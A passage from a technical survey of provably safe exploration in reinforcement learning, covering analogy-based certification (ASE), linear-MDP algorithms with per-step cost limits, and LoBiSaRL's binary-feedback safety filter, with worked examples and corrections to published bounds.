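Suppose p_min is 0.05. If a fall were possible on the practice wire, the agent would take 59 steps without one with probability at most 0.95^59, or 4.8%. After 59 steps without a fall, it can therefore rule out a fall on the practice wire with 95% confidence. With Δ = 0.04, the probability of a fall may be 0.02 higher on the high wire than on the practice wire. To rule out a fall on the high wire, the agent therefore has to bring its upper limit for the practice wire down to 0.03, which takes 99 steps without a fall.

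A smaller p_min requires more practice. At p_min = 0.001, even an exact analogy requires 2,995 steps without a fall. The number of outcomes to rule out matters much less. If the agent must rule out 10,000 outcomes with a joint confidence of 95%, the union bound allows each test an error probability of 0.0005%, and for p_min = 0.05 this raises the trials per test only from 59 to 238.

Practice can rule out a fall on the high wire only if Δ/2 is also smaller than p_min. Otherwise, the allowance for Δ alone reaches the limit, however much the agent practices. But if Δ/2 is smaller than p_min, both actions must have exactly the same possible outcomes. An outcome possible for only one of them would differ in probability by at least p_min, which is more than Δ allows. To rule out an accident by analogy, the designer must therefore make the strong claim that everything that can happen on the high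 wire has a counterpart on the low one.

The requirement is also stricter than the tightrope example suggests. If the walker falls even once while practicing, the agent knows that a fall is possible, and if the analogy is useful, it must conclude the same about the high wire. It then never certifies that step, however small the risk. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent could accept a 2% chance of being stranded, but ASE has no setting for an acceptable risk per step.

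### From practice to the goal

The certified set must also be communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state in it to any other with probability 1 without leaving the set. For example, a door that opens with probability 0.3 on each push, independently of earlier pushes, provides a way back because the agent can keep pushing until it opens, whereas a door that might be permanently locked does not.

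The agent can build the set by elimination. It starts with all harmless pairs whose possible outcomes it knows, from its own data or by analogy, and deletes every pair that could lead to a state with no remaining action. Each deletion may leave other pairs without a safe continuation, so the agent repeats the check until nothing changes. In the same way, it deletes pairs that it cannot reach from the existing safe set or cannot return from.

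For example, a ledge might lead from safe ground to a square B and then to a square C, where ice could carry the agent over the edge. Until the agent rules this out, it deletes all the actions at C, and therefore the action that moves from B to C. The action that leads back from B remains, so the agent may go as far as B. If practice on ice elsewhere shows that the agent cannot slide over the edge, it may go to C too.

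ASE uses model-based interval estimation (MBIE), an exploration algorithm that Strehl and Littman analysed in 2008, to decide which of the places left open by the elimination are worth going to. MBIE plans as if the true transition function were the one inside the confidence intervals that allows the highest reward. ASE combines MBIE with the safety check as follows.

1. For each state-action pair, compare the interval from the agent's own data with the intervals borrowed from analogous pairs, each widened by Δ, and keep the narrowest.
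2. Enlarge the certified set with all the pairs that the new intervals show to be harmless, closed and connected to the rest by a way there and back.
3. Compute the optimistic policy, which is the best policy under the most favourable plausible model. It may pass through pairs whose safety is still unknown.
4. If all the pairs on this policy's path are in the certified set, follow it.
5. If some are not, find the certified pairs that are analogous to them, travel there inside the certified set and try them. If the results show that part of the path is unsafe, compute a new optimistic policy and repeat.

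The optimistic policy thus determines what the agent needs to learn. If the policy's path crosses ice, the agent practises on safe ice, but it doesn't need to learn about climbing unless a promising path involves it. SafeMDP, by contrast, maps everything it can safely reach, whether or not any reward lies there.

Optimism is harmless here because it affects only what the agent investigates. The agent takes only actions in the certified set, and that set must be closed under every plausible model, including the least favourable.

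### The guarantee and the cost of caution

Roderick and colleagues prove that, for any accuracy ε and failure probability δ, the agent has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never taking an unsafe action and taking only a limited number of ε-suboptimal steps. They call an algorithm with both properties Safe-PAC-MDP. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

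The safety guarantee covers the entire run, however long it lasts. In Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm, small risks can add up from one plan to the next. ASE avoids this because it allows no risk when it certifies an action. An accident can happen only if one of the confidence intervals is wrong, and δ bounds the probability that any of them ever is.

A step is ε-suboptimal if the agent's expected future reward from its current state is more than ε below what the best safe policy would earn from there. Future rewards are discounted, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much, with γ slightly below 1. In simplified form, the number of such steps is at most of the order

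H · m · |S| · |A| · 1/(ε(1 − γ)) · ln(1/δ), where m ≈ |S|/ε² + (1/ε²) ln(|S||A|/ε)

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, m is roughly the number of trials needed for each pair, and H is the communication time, which measures how long the agent needs to travel between states. H appears because the agent may have to walk back to its practice ground for each trial. This form leaves out p_min, but the number of trials must also grow as p_min shrinks, as the example of the practice wire shows.

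The bound is polynomial, so it does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Doubling the number of states roughly quadruples it, and halving ε multiplies it by eight. It is still far too large to predict how long a robot would need. With 100 states, 4 actions, H = 20, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 26 billion steps, or roughly 80 years at ten steps per second, even with all constant factors set to 1. This is a worst-case limit, and an agent that needs to investigate only a few pairs can do much better.

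Counting suboptimal steps measures the loss from caution differently than regret does. Nearly all practice counts as suboptimal. If the only reward lies at the goal and γ = 0.99, ten more steps of practice lower the value of the agent's future by just under 10%. With ε set at 10% of the best possible value, only about the last ten steps of practice would not count. The count also leaves out small losses, even if they never end. An agent that stays slightly less than ε below the best safe policy forever takes no ε-suboptimal steps, although its regret grows in proportion to time. A step that loses slightly more than ε counts the same as one that loses everything.

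Roderick and colleagues compared ASE in simulation with plain MBIE, which has no safety constraint, and with Safe R-Max, a safe version of the R-MAX exploration algorithm. One task was Discrete Platformer, named after the video games in which a character jumps between platforms. ASE never entered an unsafe state, steered its exploration towards the goal, and took far fewer ε-suboptimal steps than the other safe algorithms.

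The theorem predicts no accidents when the analogies are correct, so their absence mainly confirms that the algorithm works as designed. The comparison with Safe R-Max is more informative, because the proof gives no reason to expect a large gap. R-MAX treats every state-action pair it has rarely tried as if it earned the highest possible reward, so it tries to reach all of them. The result suggests that much of the apparent inefficiency of safe exploration comes from practising things that the task doesn't require. It does not show how ASE would perform on a physical robot, where the correct value of Δ can't be read from a simulator's code.

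### Which assumptions the guarantee needs

ASE assumes a starting safe set, known rewards, correct analogies, a known p_min, and enough connections between the starting set and the best safe policy. Some of these assumptions protect the agent from accidents, and others only ensure that it eventually does well.

The agent cannot be safe without a starting safe set, because its first action would be a guess, as in the heaven-or-hell problem. The set must also include safe actions that are similar to dangerous ones, so that the agent can learn from them. A robot that starts on dry, level ground with no ice in reach can stay there safely forever, but it will never learn how ice behaves.

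The agent must know in advance which pairs are dangerous, since it cannot wait for a fatal outcome to find out. It could then learn the rewards of the harmless pairs without risk by staying inside the certified set, so safety does not require knowing all the rewards in advance.

If the designer supplies no analogies, so that Δ = 2 for any two different state-action pairs, the agent remains safe but never leaves the starting set. It can learn about an action only by taking it, and it takes only actions it has already certified as safe. ASE therefore needs analogies to expand beyond that set, and they are dangerous only if they are wrong.

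ASE also requires that the agent be able to return to where it has been learning, which protects its reward and its chance to learn more. Moldovan and Abbeel defined safety as the ability to return, but in ASE a closed set of harmless state-action pairs already prevents accidents. An agent that entered a harmless region with no exit would still be safe, but it could not go back to continue learning and might no longer be able to reach the goal.

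ASE will not go through a harmless one-way door to reach a goal, because it could not get back. Comparing ASE with the best safe policy is therefore only fair if that policy stays in a region the agent can enter and leave, and if the agent can establish that the path there is safe by practising on state-action pairs it can already reach. If either condition fails, ASE is still safe but may do much worse than the best safe policy forever.

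In one respect, this requires less prior knowledge than the Mars rover needed. An agent using ASE could be told only that two slopes of equal steepness and material behave alike, and could learn how steep a slope it can climb by practising on a small mound in its starting area. But if the crater walls are steeper than anything in that area, the agent has nothing to practise on, while the rover's rule would still apply.

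### When an analogy is wrong

If Δ is too large, the agent's borrowed intervals are wider than necessary, so it loses reward by practising longer or by never certifying a path that is in fact safe. Setting Δ too small can be fatal. Suppose the practice wire hangs in a sheltered hall, while on the high wire a gust throws the walker off in one step out of ten. If the designer forgets the wind and sets Δ = 0, the agent practises without a fall and certifies the high wire, where it has only a 12% chance of completing a 20-step crossing (0.9^20). Further practice in the hall would only make the agent more confident that the high wire is safe.

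The theorem's probability of 1 − δ accounts only for the chance that random data mislead the agent when the assumptions are true. It does not account for the chance that the assumptions are false, so a smaller δ, such as 0.001, would not make the agent any less likely to walk onto the windy wire.

The analogy map can be wrong even if the designer is right that two actions are similar. For example, suppose a robot sometimes drifts sideways on two ledges. When it drifts on the practice ledge, it always goes left. The other ledge is a mirror image, so there it drifts right, towards the drop. If the map matches left on one ledge with right on the other, the agent predicts this correctly. If the designer matches left with left instead, the agent expects to drift left and bump harmlessly into the wall.

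Setting p_min too high has a similar effect. If the true chance of a fall is 0.1% per step but the designer sets p_min to 5%, the agent has a 94% chance of getting through 59 practice steps without a fall. If it does, it treats a fall as impossible, and on the high wire it has about a 5% chance of falling in every 50 steps.

A designer has little room to guard against these errors by choosing a larger Δ and a smaller p_min, because the analogy helps rule out an accident only while Δ is less than twice p_min. Each of these precautions brings the agent closer to the point where it can't certify anything new as safe.

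Data can expose some false analogies. If the agent has practised two supposedly analogous actions and their observed outcomes differ by more than Δ plus the two confidence radii, at least one assumption must be wrong. But the agent can only compare actions it has already taken. For example, two practice wires in the same hall would give the same results without showing how wind affects a wire outside.

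## Obeying a limit at every step with linear models (2021 to 2023)

ASE can use evidence about one action to judge another only if its designer has declared the two similar and quantified their difference. A linear model replaces these pairwise declarations with a formula. The designer describes every action by the same few measurements, and the agent learns how much each measurement adds to the danger. The agent can then estimate the danger of an action it has never taken.

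*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) uses such a model to obey a constraint at every step. Each action has a cost between 0 and 1, such as the strain it puts on a motor, and the agent must keep this cost at or below a known limit τ. The agent doesn't know the cost function, but it gets a noisy reading of the cost after every action. A cost that rises gradually is easier to learn about than a rare accident, because readings well below the limit help the agent estimate which actions would exceed it.

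### From features to a certified set

The agent acts for K episodes of H steps each. A feature map describes every state-action pair by d numbers, φ_1 to φ_d, and the cost is a weighted sum of them:

c(s, a) = γ_1 φ_1(s, a) + … + γ_d φ_d(s, a)

The agent knows the features but not the weights γ, which may differ between steps of the episode. Rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of the same features, with their own unknown weights, which makes the process a linear MDP.

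In each episode, the algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, does the following.

1. It fits the cost weights to all the readings so far and computes a confidence region, the set of weights that are consistent with the data at the stated confidence.
2. For each action, it finds the highest cost that any weights in this region would give. This worst-case cost equals the estimated cost plus a confidence radius u, which is large if the agent has little experience in the direction of that action's features.
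3. It certifies the actions whose worst-case cost is at most τ.
4. Among the certified actions, it takes the one with the highest optimistic estimate of future reward.

As in ASE, the agent is pessimistic about safety and optimistic about reward.

Suppose a cart has a speed dial x that runs from 0 (standing still) to 1 (full speed), and the limit τ on the cost is 0.4. The two features are 1 − x and x, so the cost is γ_1(1 − x) + γ_2 x. The agent knows that standing still has a cost of 0.1, so γ_1 = 0.1. The true cost of full speed, γ_2, is 0.7, but at first the agent knows only that it is at most 1. The cost at setting x is therefore at most 0.1 + 0.9x, so the agent can certify settings up to 0.33.

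The agent now drives at 0.33. If the readings have a standard deviation of 0.1, 100 of them give the average cost at that speed to within 0.02 (two standard errors). An error of 0.02 at a third of full speed becomes 0.06 at full speed, so if the estimate happens to be exactly right, the agent's upper bound on γ_2 is 0.76. It can then certify settings up to 0.45, which it has never tried.

| Trials | Highest plausible cost of full speed | Fastest certified setting |
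|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 100 at 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 100 more at 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 more at 0.47 | 0.704 | 0.497 |

The fastest setting that is really safe is 0.5. The certified set approaches it from below, quickly at first and then slowly. The actual algorithm approaches it more slowly because its intervals must hold jointly for all states, steps and episodes.

### Why every state needs a known safe action

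In the example, the agent could start because it knew one safe setting and its cost. Amani and colleagues require the agent to know, in every state, a safe action and its cost, which must be strictly below τ. Without this knowledge, the agent would have to guess its first action in an unfamiliar state. The known action also ensures that the certified set is never empty, so the agent always has an allowed action.

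Together, these actions form a safe baseline policy, which is a lot to know in advance. The assumption also removes the difference between a per-step constraint and a long-term one. If every state has a safe action, the model has no irrecoverable states, such as that of the car one metre from the wall, and the agent can check each step without looking ahead.

If the agent doesn't know the cost of the safe action in advance, it has to measure it first. Amani and colleagues show that this takes between 16 log(K)/Δ² and 64 log(K)/Δ² trials in each state, where K is the number of episodes and Δ is the gap between that cost and the limit. With 10,000 episodes and a gap of 0.5, the agent needs between about 590 and 2,360 trials per state. With a gap of 0.1, it needs at least 14,700, which is more than the number of episodes. Measuring each state separately soon becomes impractical when there are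 many states.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) does not require a known safe action, but its algorithm, LSVI-AE, breaks the limit while it learns. For linear costs, the bound on the total violation grows in proportion to H√(dK), ignoring logarithmic factors. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, but this does not protect an agent that must never break the limit.

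### Getting from safe actions to better ones

A known safe action helps little if there are no actions between it and the better ones. If the cart's dial had only the settings 0 and 1, the agent would stand still forever, because it would learn nothing about γ_2 by standing still and so could never certify that full speed is safe. Amani and colleagues give a similar example with two actions, in which the agent never discovers that the more rewarding one is safe.

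They therefore assume star convexity, meaning that every point on the straight line in feature space between the known safe action and any available action is also an available action. The regret bound depends on this assumption, but safety does not. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, object that it fails in ordinary driving. A car merging at an intersection can drive slowly and let the oncoming traffic pass, or accelerate hard and go first, but accelerating halfway could cause a collision. Their algorithm needs small variations around the known safe action and intermediate actions near the safety limit to be available, but not the whole line. It begins by trying the small variations at random until its estimate of the safe set is stable.

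A randomised version of the 2021 algorithm, RSLUCB-QVI, also avoids the assumption, by limiting only the average cost of a random choice between actions. The agent can then choose randomly between standing still and full speed, so it doesn't need the speeds in between. This gives weaker protection. With a limit of 0.1, the agent may take an action of cost 1 in one step out of ten if its alternative has zero cost.

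### How much reward the caution costs

The agent chooses from the certified set, which is usually smaller than the true safe set, so the best safe action may be missing from it. Let m be the margin between the limit and the cost of the known safe action, and let u be the confidence radius of the best safe action. Amani and colleagues prove that if the best safe action is still uncertified, the agent can certify at least a share m/(m + 2u) of the line from the known safe action to the best one. After 100 trials, the cart has m = 0.3 and, at the best setting of 0.5, u = 0.03. The guaranteed share is therefore 83%, and the agent has certified 91%.

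To keep the agent exploring in the right direction, the best certified action has to look at least as good as the missing one really is. The algorithm achieves this by enlarging its exploration bonus. The value of an action is at most H, and it is enough to multiply the ordinary bonus by

κ = 2H/m + 1

For H = 10, κ is about 68 at a margin of 0.3 and 201 at a margin of 0.1. With high probability, the total regret over K episodes is then at most of the order

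κ √(d³ H⁴ K)

where m is now the smallest margin in any state at any step. The order leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. Because the regret grows with √K, four times as many episodes halve the average loss per episode.

The bound describes how fast the loss shrinks, but it is much too loose to predict the size of the loss. In one simulation, Amani and colleagues used five features, three steps per episode, 10,000 episodes and a limit of 0.5. The agent could lose at most 30,000 in total reward, but the formula gives about 131,000 even at the widest possible margin. The bound is smaller than the maximum possible loss only after about 190,000 episodes. SLUCB-QVI never broke the limit in the simulation. An unsafe algorithm that subtracted a penalty for cost from its reward did break it, and raising the penalty reduced both its violations and its reward.

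The 2021 proof of the regret bound also contains an error, according to Roknilamouki and colleagues. The proof must control the estimation error for every value function the algorithm might compute, which it does by counting the substantially different ones. It reuses a count from work without safety constraints, where the set of allowed actions is fixed. Here the certified set changes with the data, so the same estimates of future reward can lead to very different values. Roknilamouki and colleagues repair the proof for the star-convex case, but the resulting bound has an extra factor that grows slowly as the margin shrinks. The safety guarantee is unaffected because it depends only on the confidence region for the cost weights.

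### When a safe action leads to an unsafe state

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) drops the assumption that every state has a safe action. The cost, c(s, a, s′), also depends on the next state s′. An action is unsafe if any next state it could lead to, however unlikely, would push the cost over the limit. A state is unsafe if all its actions are unsafe. Irrecoverable states are therefore possible again, and the agent has to look ahead to avoid them.

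Their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, finds such actions by working backwards from the last step of the episode. At each step, it certifies an action only if

- the worst-case cost is within the limit for every possible next state, and
- every possible next state is already in the certified set for the following step.

A state is in the certified set if it has at least one certified action. Suppose a corridor is smooth and entering it has a cost of only 0.1, but both of its exits lead over a flooded floor at a cost of 0.9. With a limit of 0.4, neither exit passes the first test, so the corridor is not in the certified set. One step earlier, the action that enters the corridor therefore fails the second test, as does any action with even a 1% chance of letting the cart slip into it. The certified set resembles ASE's closed set, except that it covers a fixed number of steps and does not require a way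 back.

The agent knows the following at the start.

- For every action in every state, it knows which next states are possible, though not how probable each one is.
- It knows a seed safe subgraph, which consists of a policy and all the states that the policy can reach from the starting state, with every transition inside it safe. For one transition at each step, it also knows the exact cost.
- It knows the reward function, which the 2021 algorithm has to learn.
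- It knows the features of every transition, the limit, and bounds on the size of the weights and the noise.

The seed subgraph is a safe baseline policy for the states that can occur under it. It doesn't give the agent a safe action in every state, but the agent still starts with a policy it could follow safely forever.

The list of possible next states matters even more. If a dangerous state is missing from the list, the agent may enter it. If the list includes a dangerous state that cannot occur, the agent may avoid the best action forever, so its regret grows in proportion to time. ASE has to learn from experience which outcomes are impossible, whereas LSVI-NEW gets this information from its designer. LSVI-NEW does learn the transition probabilities, but it uses them only to plan for reward, and its safety check relies on the designer's list for what it needs to know about the dynamics.

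For the regret bound, Shi and colleagues also assume a form of star convexity, and that similar safe choices bring similar rewards and lead to similar situations later. The agent first spends some episodes exploring inside the seed subgraph. Afterwards it needs additional exploration bonuses, because it may know exactly what the best first action costs and still be unable to take it while a later step remains uncertified. With high probability, its regret is at most of the order

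d H³ √(dK) / Δ_c, where Δ_c = τ − c_0 − v

Here d is the number of features, H the number of steps per episode, K the number of episodes and τ the limit. c_0 is the highest known cost in the seed subgraph, v is an upper bound on how much the cost of a single action can vary with the next state, and Δ_c is the remaining safety margin. Apart from the definition of the margin, this bound has the same order as the 2021 bound, so looking ahead does not make it grow faster with the number of episodes.

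The term v can be large enough to make Δ_c negative, and the regret bound then no longer applies. For example, if some action costs 0.1 when the wheels grip and 0.6 when they slip, v is at least 0.5, so Δ_c is negative with a limit of 0.4 and a known cost of 0.1. Because v is a maximum over all actions, this happens even if the agent never needs to take that action.

### A price that no algorithm can avoid

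A better algorithm might improve on these upper bounds, but only up to a point. Shi and colleagues state that for any safe algorithm there are problems where its regret is at least

max{ dH√K / (16√2), H / (24 Δ_c²) }

provided that K is at least 32 times this amount. The first term comes from the difficulty of learning without any safety constraint. The second is the price of safety. For H = 10, it is about 42 at a margin of 0.1 and about 4,170 at a margin of 0.01, which is as much reward as the agent could earn in 417 perfect episodes.

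The proof compares two worlds that differ only in whether one rewarding action is safe. The action's cost is Δ_c above the limit in one world and Δ_c below it in the other. When the margin Δ_c is small, noise in the readings makes this difference hard to detect. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the agent needs at least 1/(4Δ_c²) readings of the action to tell the worlds apart, or 2,500 when Δ_c is 0.01, and it loses reward while it collects them.

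The proof's count of these readings is flawed because it has the agent take the doubtful action in the world where that action is unsafe, which a safe agent should avoid. But the number of readings depends on the margin in the same way if the agent keeps to safe actions. Suppose v is zero, and the agent tests an action halfway between the known safe one and the doubtful one. Its cost is exactly τ in the bad world and τ − Δ_c in the good one, so it is allowed in both. The two costs are half as far apart as before, so the agent needs four times as many readings. In the good world, it loses reward with each reading because it could have taken the better action instead.

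The loss of reward due to safety in the lower bound does not grow with K, but in the upper bound 1/Δ_c multiplies the term that grows with √K. Shi and colleagues describe the two bounds as matching within a factor of H²√d, but over many episodes they also differ by a factor of 1/Δ_c. We therefore know that a small margin reduces reward, but not whether that loss must keep growing with K. Even a fixed loss can matter for a long time. With five features, ten steps and a margin of 0.01, it is the larger of the lower bound's two terms until about 3.6 million episodes.

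### Can the linear assumption be checked?

Any process with finitely many states and actions is linear if every state-action pair has its own feature. But trying one action then gives no information about any other, just as in ASE without analogies. Assuming linearity is useful only if a small number of features is enough, and it may not be.

For safety, only the costs have to be linear in the features. If the rewards or transition probabilities are not linear, the agent may plan badly, but its safety check still holds in the 2021 model. To be safe, LSVI-NEW also needs a correct list of next states.

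As with a false analogy in ASE, the agent can detect an error in the linear model only at actions it has taken. Suppose the cart's cost actually rises with the square of its speed, as 0.1 + 1.8x². At the setting 0.33 the cost is 0.3, which matches the linear model with γ_2 = 0.7. After 100 trials there, the agent certifies 0.45 as safe and expects a cost of about 0.37. The true cost is 0.46, over the limit of 0.4. The agent would eventually detect the error from its readings at 0.45, but only after breaking the constraint. With more trials at 0.33, it would certify settings close to 0.5, where the true cost is 0.55.

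A designer who suspects that the cost is curved can add x² as a third feature, which makes the cost linear in the features again. Because the regret bound grows as d^1.5, going from two features to three nearly doubles the bound. Adding x² also breaks star convexity, because the features of the cart's settings now lie on a curve, and the points on a straight line between two of them don't correspond to any setting of the dial.

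The published experiments don't test the assumption, because Amani and colleagues constructed the features to satisfy it. They tried the randomised version on Frozen Lake, a 10 by 10 grid where the agent moves as intended with probability 0.9 and otherwise slips sideways. They chose the 100 features by solving equations that reproduce the true movement probabilities, so the designer has to know the dynamics that the agent is supposed to learn. The algorithm performed about as well as a method with a teacher who intervenes to prevent unsafe actions, and its episodes were a tenth as long.

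In that experiment, the cost of an action was the probability of moving onto a dangerous square, and the limit was 0.1. An agent that acted exactly at the limit for 50 steps would have only about a 0.5% chance of avoiding every dangerous square.

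## Certifying a whole episode from yes-or-no safety signals (LoBiSaRL, 2024)

The linear methods rely on a numerical cost after every action, so the agent can tell when it is nearing a limit. Safety feedback is often only yes or no. A crash detector registers only whether a crash occurred, and a person watching a robot can more easily say that a move was unsafe than how unsafe it was. Wachi and colleagues designed Long-term Binary-feedback Safe RL (LoBiSaRL) for such signals. It aims to satisfy the long-term constraint with probability at least 1 − δ, although transitions are random and the agent does not know their probabilities.

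The agent starts with a conservative reference policy, which keeps the state from moving far in one step, rather than a safe baseline policy. For a self-driving car, Wachi and colleagues suggest driving at a low constant speed. This is not safe in every state, since a slow car can still hit a wall, but it limits how quickly the situation can get worse. The method's guarantee depends on that limit.

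### A logistic model of safety

As in the linear methods, the designer describes every state-action pair by a list of m features, and the agent has to learn their weights. The weighted sum is the safety value f, and a logistic curve μ turns it into a probability that the action is safe:

f(s, a) = w_1 φ_1(s, a) + … + w_m φ_m(s, a)

Pr{ g(s, a) = 1 } = μ(f(s, a)), where μ(f) = e^f / (1 + e^f)

A safety value of 0 means a 50% chance of being safe, 3 means about 95%, and 8 means about 99.97%. The curve keeps every prediction between 0 and 1, which a plain weighted sum would not do.

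In this model, whether an action causes harm is random. The same action in the same state may be harmless 2,999 times and harmful once, so even if all the weights were known, an agent would have to account for the risk adding up over the episode.

### Two lower bounds on present safety

The agent has two ways to bound the safety value of an action from below. One uses data. The agent fits the weights by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the observed labels most probable. It then subtracts a confidence radius, much as the linear methods add one to an estimated cost:

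ℓ_data(s, a) = estimated f(s, a) − β · u(s, a)

Here u measures how little data the agent has in the direction of the action's features, and β sets the confidence level, 1 − Δ.

The other bound uses no labels. It begins with the safety value of the reference policy's action in the starting state, f♯(s_1), and subtracts the most that safety can have fallen since then. Let x_t be the departure at step t, the distance between the action the agent takes and the one the reference policy would take. Then

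ℓ_Lip(s_t, a_t) = f♯(s_1) − L1 [ L2 t + L3 (x_1 + … + x_{t−1}) + x_t ]

The constants L1, L2 and L3 come from Lipschitz assumptions explained below. To use this bound, the agent has to know f♯(s_1), or at least a guaranteed lower bound on it.

LoBiSaRL uses the larger of the two lower bounds on the safety value. If one is 5 and the other is 7, the safety value is at least 7. Taking the larger bound does not reduce the confidence level, because the Lipschitz bound always holds if its assumptions are true. Early in training, the data bound is usually too low to be useful, so the agent relies on the Lipschitz bound. The Lipschitz bound never improves with experience, so the data bound can later become the larger of the two.

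### How safety can erode

The agent also needs a lower bound on safety at later steps, in states it has not reached yet. Wachi and colleagues derive one by limiting how far the safety value can fall in a single step.

LoBiSaRL assumes that the state can move at most d̄ + η x_t in one step, where x_t measures the departure from the reference policy. Under the reference policy, x_t is zero, so the state moves at most d̄. Each unit of departure raises this limit by η. The safety check requires no other knowledge of the dynamics. The limit must hold for every possible outcome, however improbable, so a gust that throws a drone across the room once in a million steps would violate it.

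The agent's action may change too. The reference policy is Lipschitz continuous with constant L♯, so the reference action changes by at most L♯ times the distance the state moves. The agent may differ from the reference action by x_t now and by x_{t+1} at the next step. By the triangle inequality, the agent's action changes by at most x_t + x_{t+1} plus the change in the reference action.

The features change by at most L_φ times these two movements together, and the safety value by at most √m times the change in the features, because Wachi and colleagues assume that the weight vector is no longer than √m. In one step, the safety value therefore falls by at most

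L1 [ L2 + (L3 − 1) x_t + x_{t+1} ]

where L1 = √m · L_φ, L2 = (1 + L♯) d̄ and L3 = 2 + η(1 + L♯). Adding up these amounts from the present step t to the last step T gives

f(s_T, a_T) ≥ f(s_t, a_t) − L1 [ L2 (T − t) + (L3 − 1) x_t + L3 (x_{t+1} + … + x_{T−1}) + x_T ]

- L2 (T − t) is unavoidable drift, which the bound has to allow for even if the agent follows the reference policy exactly.
- (L3 − 1) x_t is the effect of the present departure on later steps.
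- The remaining terms are the effect of later departures. Most of them carry the full weight L3, because such a departure can lower the safety value when the agent makes it and again afterwards.

The drift term is pessimistic because it adds up every small movement as if all of them went in the most harmful direction. A hovering drone that drifts by up to a centimetre per step and keeps correcting itself may never be more than two centimetres from its intended position, but the bound allows for half a metre after 50 steps. The agent cannot learn that the real drift is smaller, because the designer fixes the constants in advance. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the transition probabilities from samples and requires safety under the worst probabilities consistent with those samples.

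### The action filter and the Lagrange multiplier

To decide whether to allow an action, the agent supposes that it will follow the reference policy after the present step. Later departures are then zero, and the action passes if

ℓ(s_t, a) − L1 [ L2 (T − t) + (L3 − 1) x_t ] ≥ z

where ℓ is the larger of the two lower bounds and z is the safety value required at every step. The algorithm uses this filter as follows.

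1. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward minus λ times a weighted sum of the present and later departures.
2. It computes which actions in the current state pass the filter.
3. If the policy's action passes, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it takes the closest action that does pass.
4. It observes the next state, the reward and the safety label, and updates its estimate of future reward.
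5. After the episode, it adjusts λ according to the smallest margin ℓ − z that occurred.

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which penalises using up a constraint. The agent can take bolder actions if the smallest margin was large, but should stay closer to the reference policy if it was small. A badly chosen λ reduces reward but does not make the agent unsafe, because every action still has to pass the filter. The printed optimisation problem chooses λ to minimise the objective. Taken literally, this would raise λ without limit as soon as the agent departed at all from the reference policy. Adjusting λ from the observed margin avoids this.

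### Choosing the threshold

Theorem 1 of the paper links the threshold z to the joint safety target, but its formula is wrong. It sets δ = 1 − (1 − μ(z))^(T−t), so the guaranteed probability of a safe episode is (1 − μ(z))^(T−t). The appendix derives this from the claim that each action is safe with probability at least 1 − μ(z). By the model's definition, that minimum is μ(z), and 1 − μ(z) is the largest permitted chance of harm. With μ(z) = 0.999 and a 50-step episode, the printed formula would give a guaranteed probability of 0.001^49, or 10^−147.

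The exponent is also one too small, because there are T − t + 1 actions from step t to step T. At the last step, the printed exponent is zero, which would make the final action certain to be safe. The corrected guarantee is

Pr{ every action from t to T is safe } ≥ μ(z)^(T−t+1)

The rest of the argument supports this version, and the paper's condition for a single step, μ(z) = 1 − δ, agrees with it. Wachi and colleagues' poster and conference slides repeat the formula for δ. Both also put a minus sign in front of (L3 − 1) x_t, where the paper correctly has a plus sign. With the minus sign, a larger departure would seem to make the future safer.

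The guarantee holds only if the confidence bound holds, and that bound has its own probability of failure, Δ. If Δ and δ are both 5%, the overall chance of a safe episode is at least about 90%.

The designer should also keep z fixed during the episode, although the constraint seems to allow a lower threshold as fewer steps remain. The constraint requires a 95% chance of safety from the present step to the end, so an agent that lowered the threshold at every step would get a new 5% risk allowance each time. Over 50 steps, its chance of a completely safe episode could fall to 0.95^(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50), or about 79%. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent accumulates risk in a similar way when it resets its home state at every step.

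### A worked example

Let L1 = 1, L2 = 0.01 and L3 = 2.5, and let the reference action have a safety value of 8 in the starting state. These constants would fit, for example, a reference policy that always takes the same action (L♯ = 0), with d̄ = 0.01 and η = 0.5. The target is a 95% chance that the whole episode is safe. The agent has no useful data yet, so it relies on the Lipschitz bound.

For 50 steps, each action must be safe with probability 0.95^(1/50), or 99.897%, which corresponds to a threshold of z = ln(0.99897/0.00103), or about 6.88. An action with departure x_1 has a present safety value of at least 8 − 0.01 − x_1. Future drift can take away another 0.49, and the effect of the departure on later steps another 1.5 x_1. The action therefore passes if

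8 − 0.50 − 2.5 x_1 ≥ 6.88

so the first departure may be about 0.25. If the numbers are speeds and the reference policy drives at 1 metre per second, the agent may start at up to 1.25.

| | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Required chance of safety at each step | 99.897% | 99.949% |
| Threshold z | 6.88 | 7.58 |
| Lowest safety value under the reference policy | 7.50 | 7.00 |
| Largest first departure | 0.25 | no action passes |

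Doubling the episode length raises the threshold and doubles the drift. In a 100-step episode, even the reference action fails the filter. With these constants, the agent can certify episodes of at most 73 steps.

The reference policy may still be safe enough. If its safety value stayed at 8, it would complete 100 safe steps with probability 97%. The filter can certify only 91% because its calculation allows for the possibility that the value might fall to 7 and uses that lowest value for every step. Using a separate bound for each step, from 7.99 at the first to 7.00 at the last, would raise the certified probability to 94.4%. Most of the gap between 91% and the 95% target therefore comes from using one threshold for all steps, which simplifies the calculation but makes it more cautious than the assumptions require.

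The allowance of 0.25 has to last for the whole episode. If the agent certifies its actions by the Lipschitz bound alone, the filter at any step t simplifies to

f♯(s_1) − L1 [ L2 T + L3 (x_1 + … + x_t) ] ≥ z

The agent can depart from the reference policy by 0.25 once or by 0.005 at each of 50 steps. After that, it has to follow the reference policy exactly unless data give it a better bound.

### How much prior knowledge has been dropped

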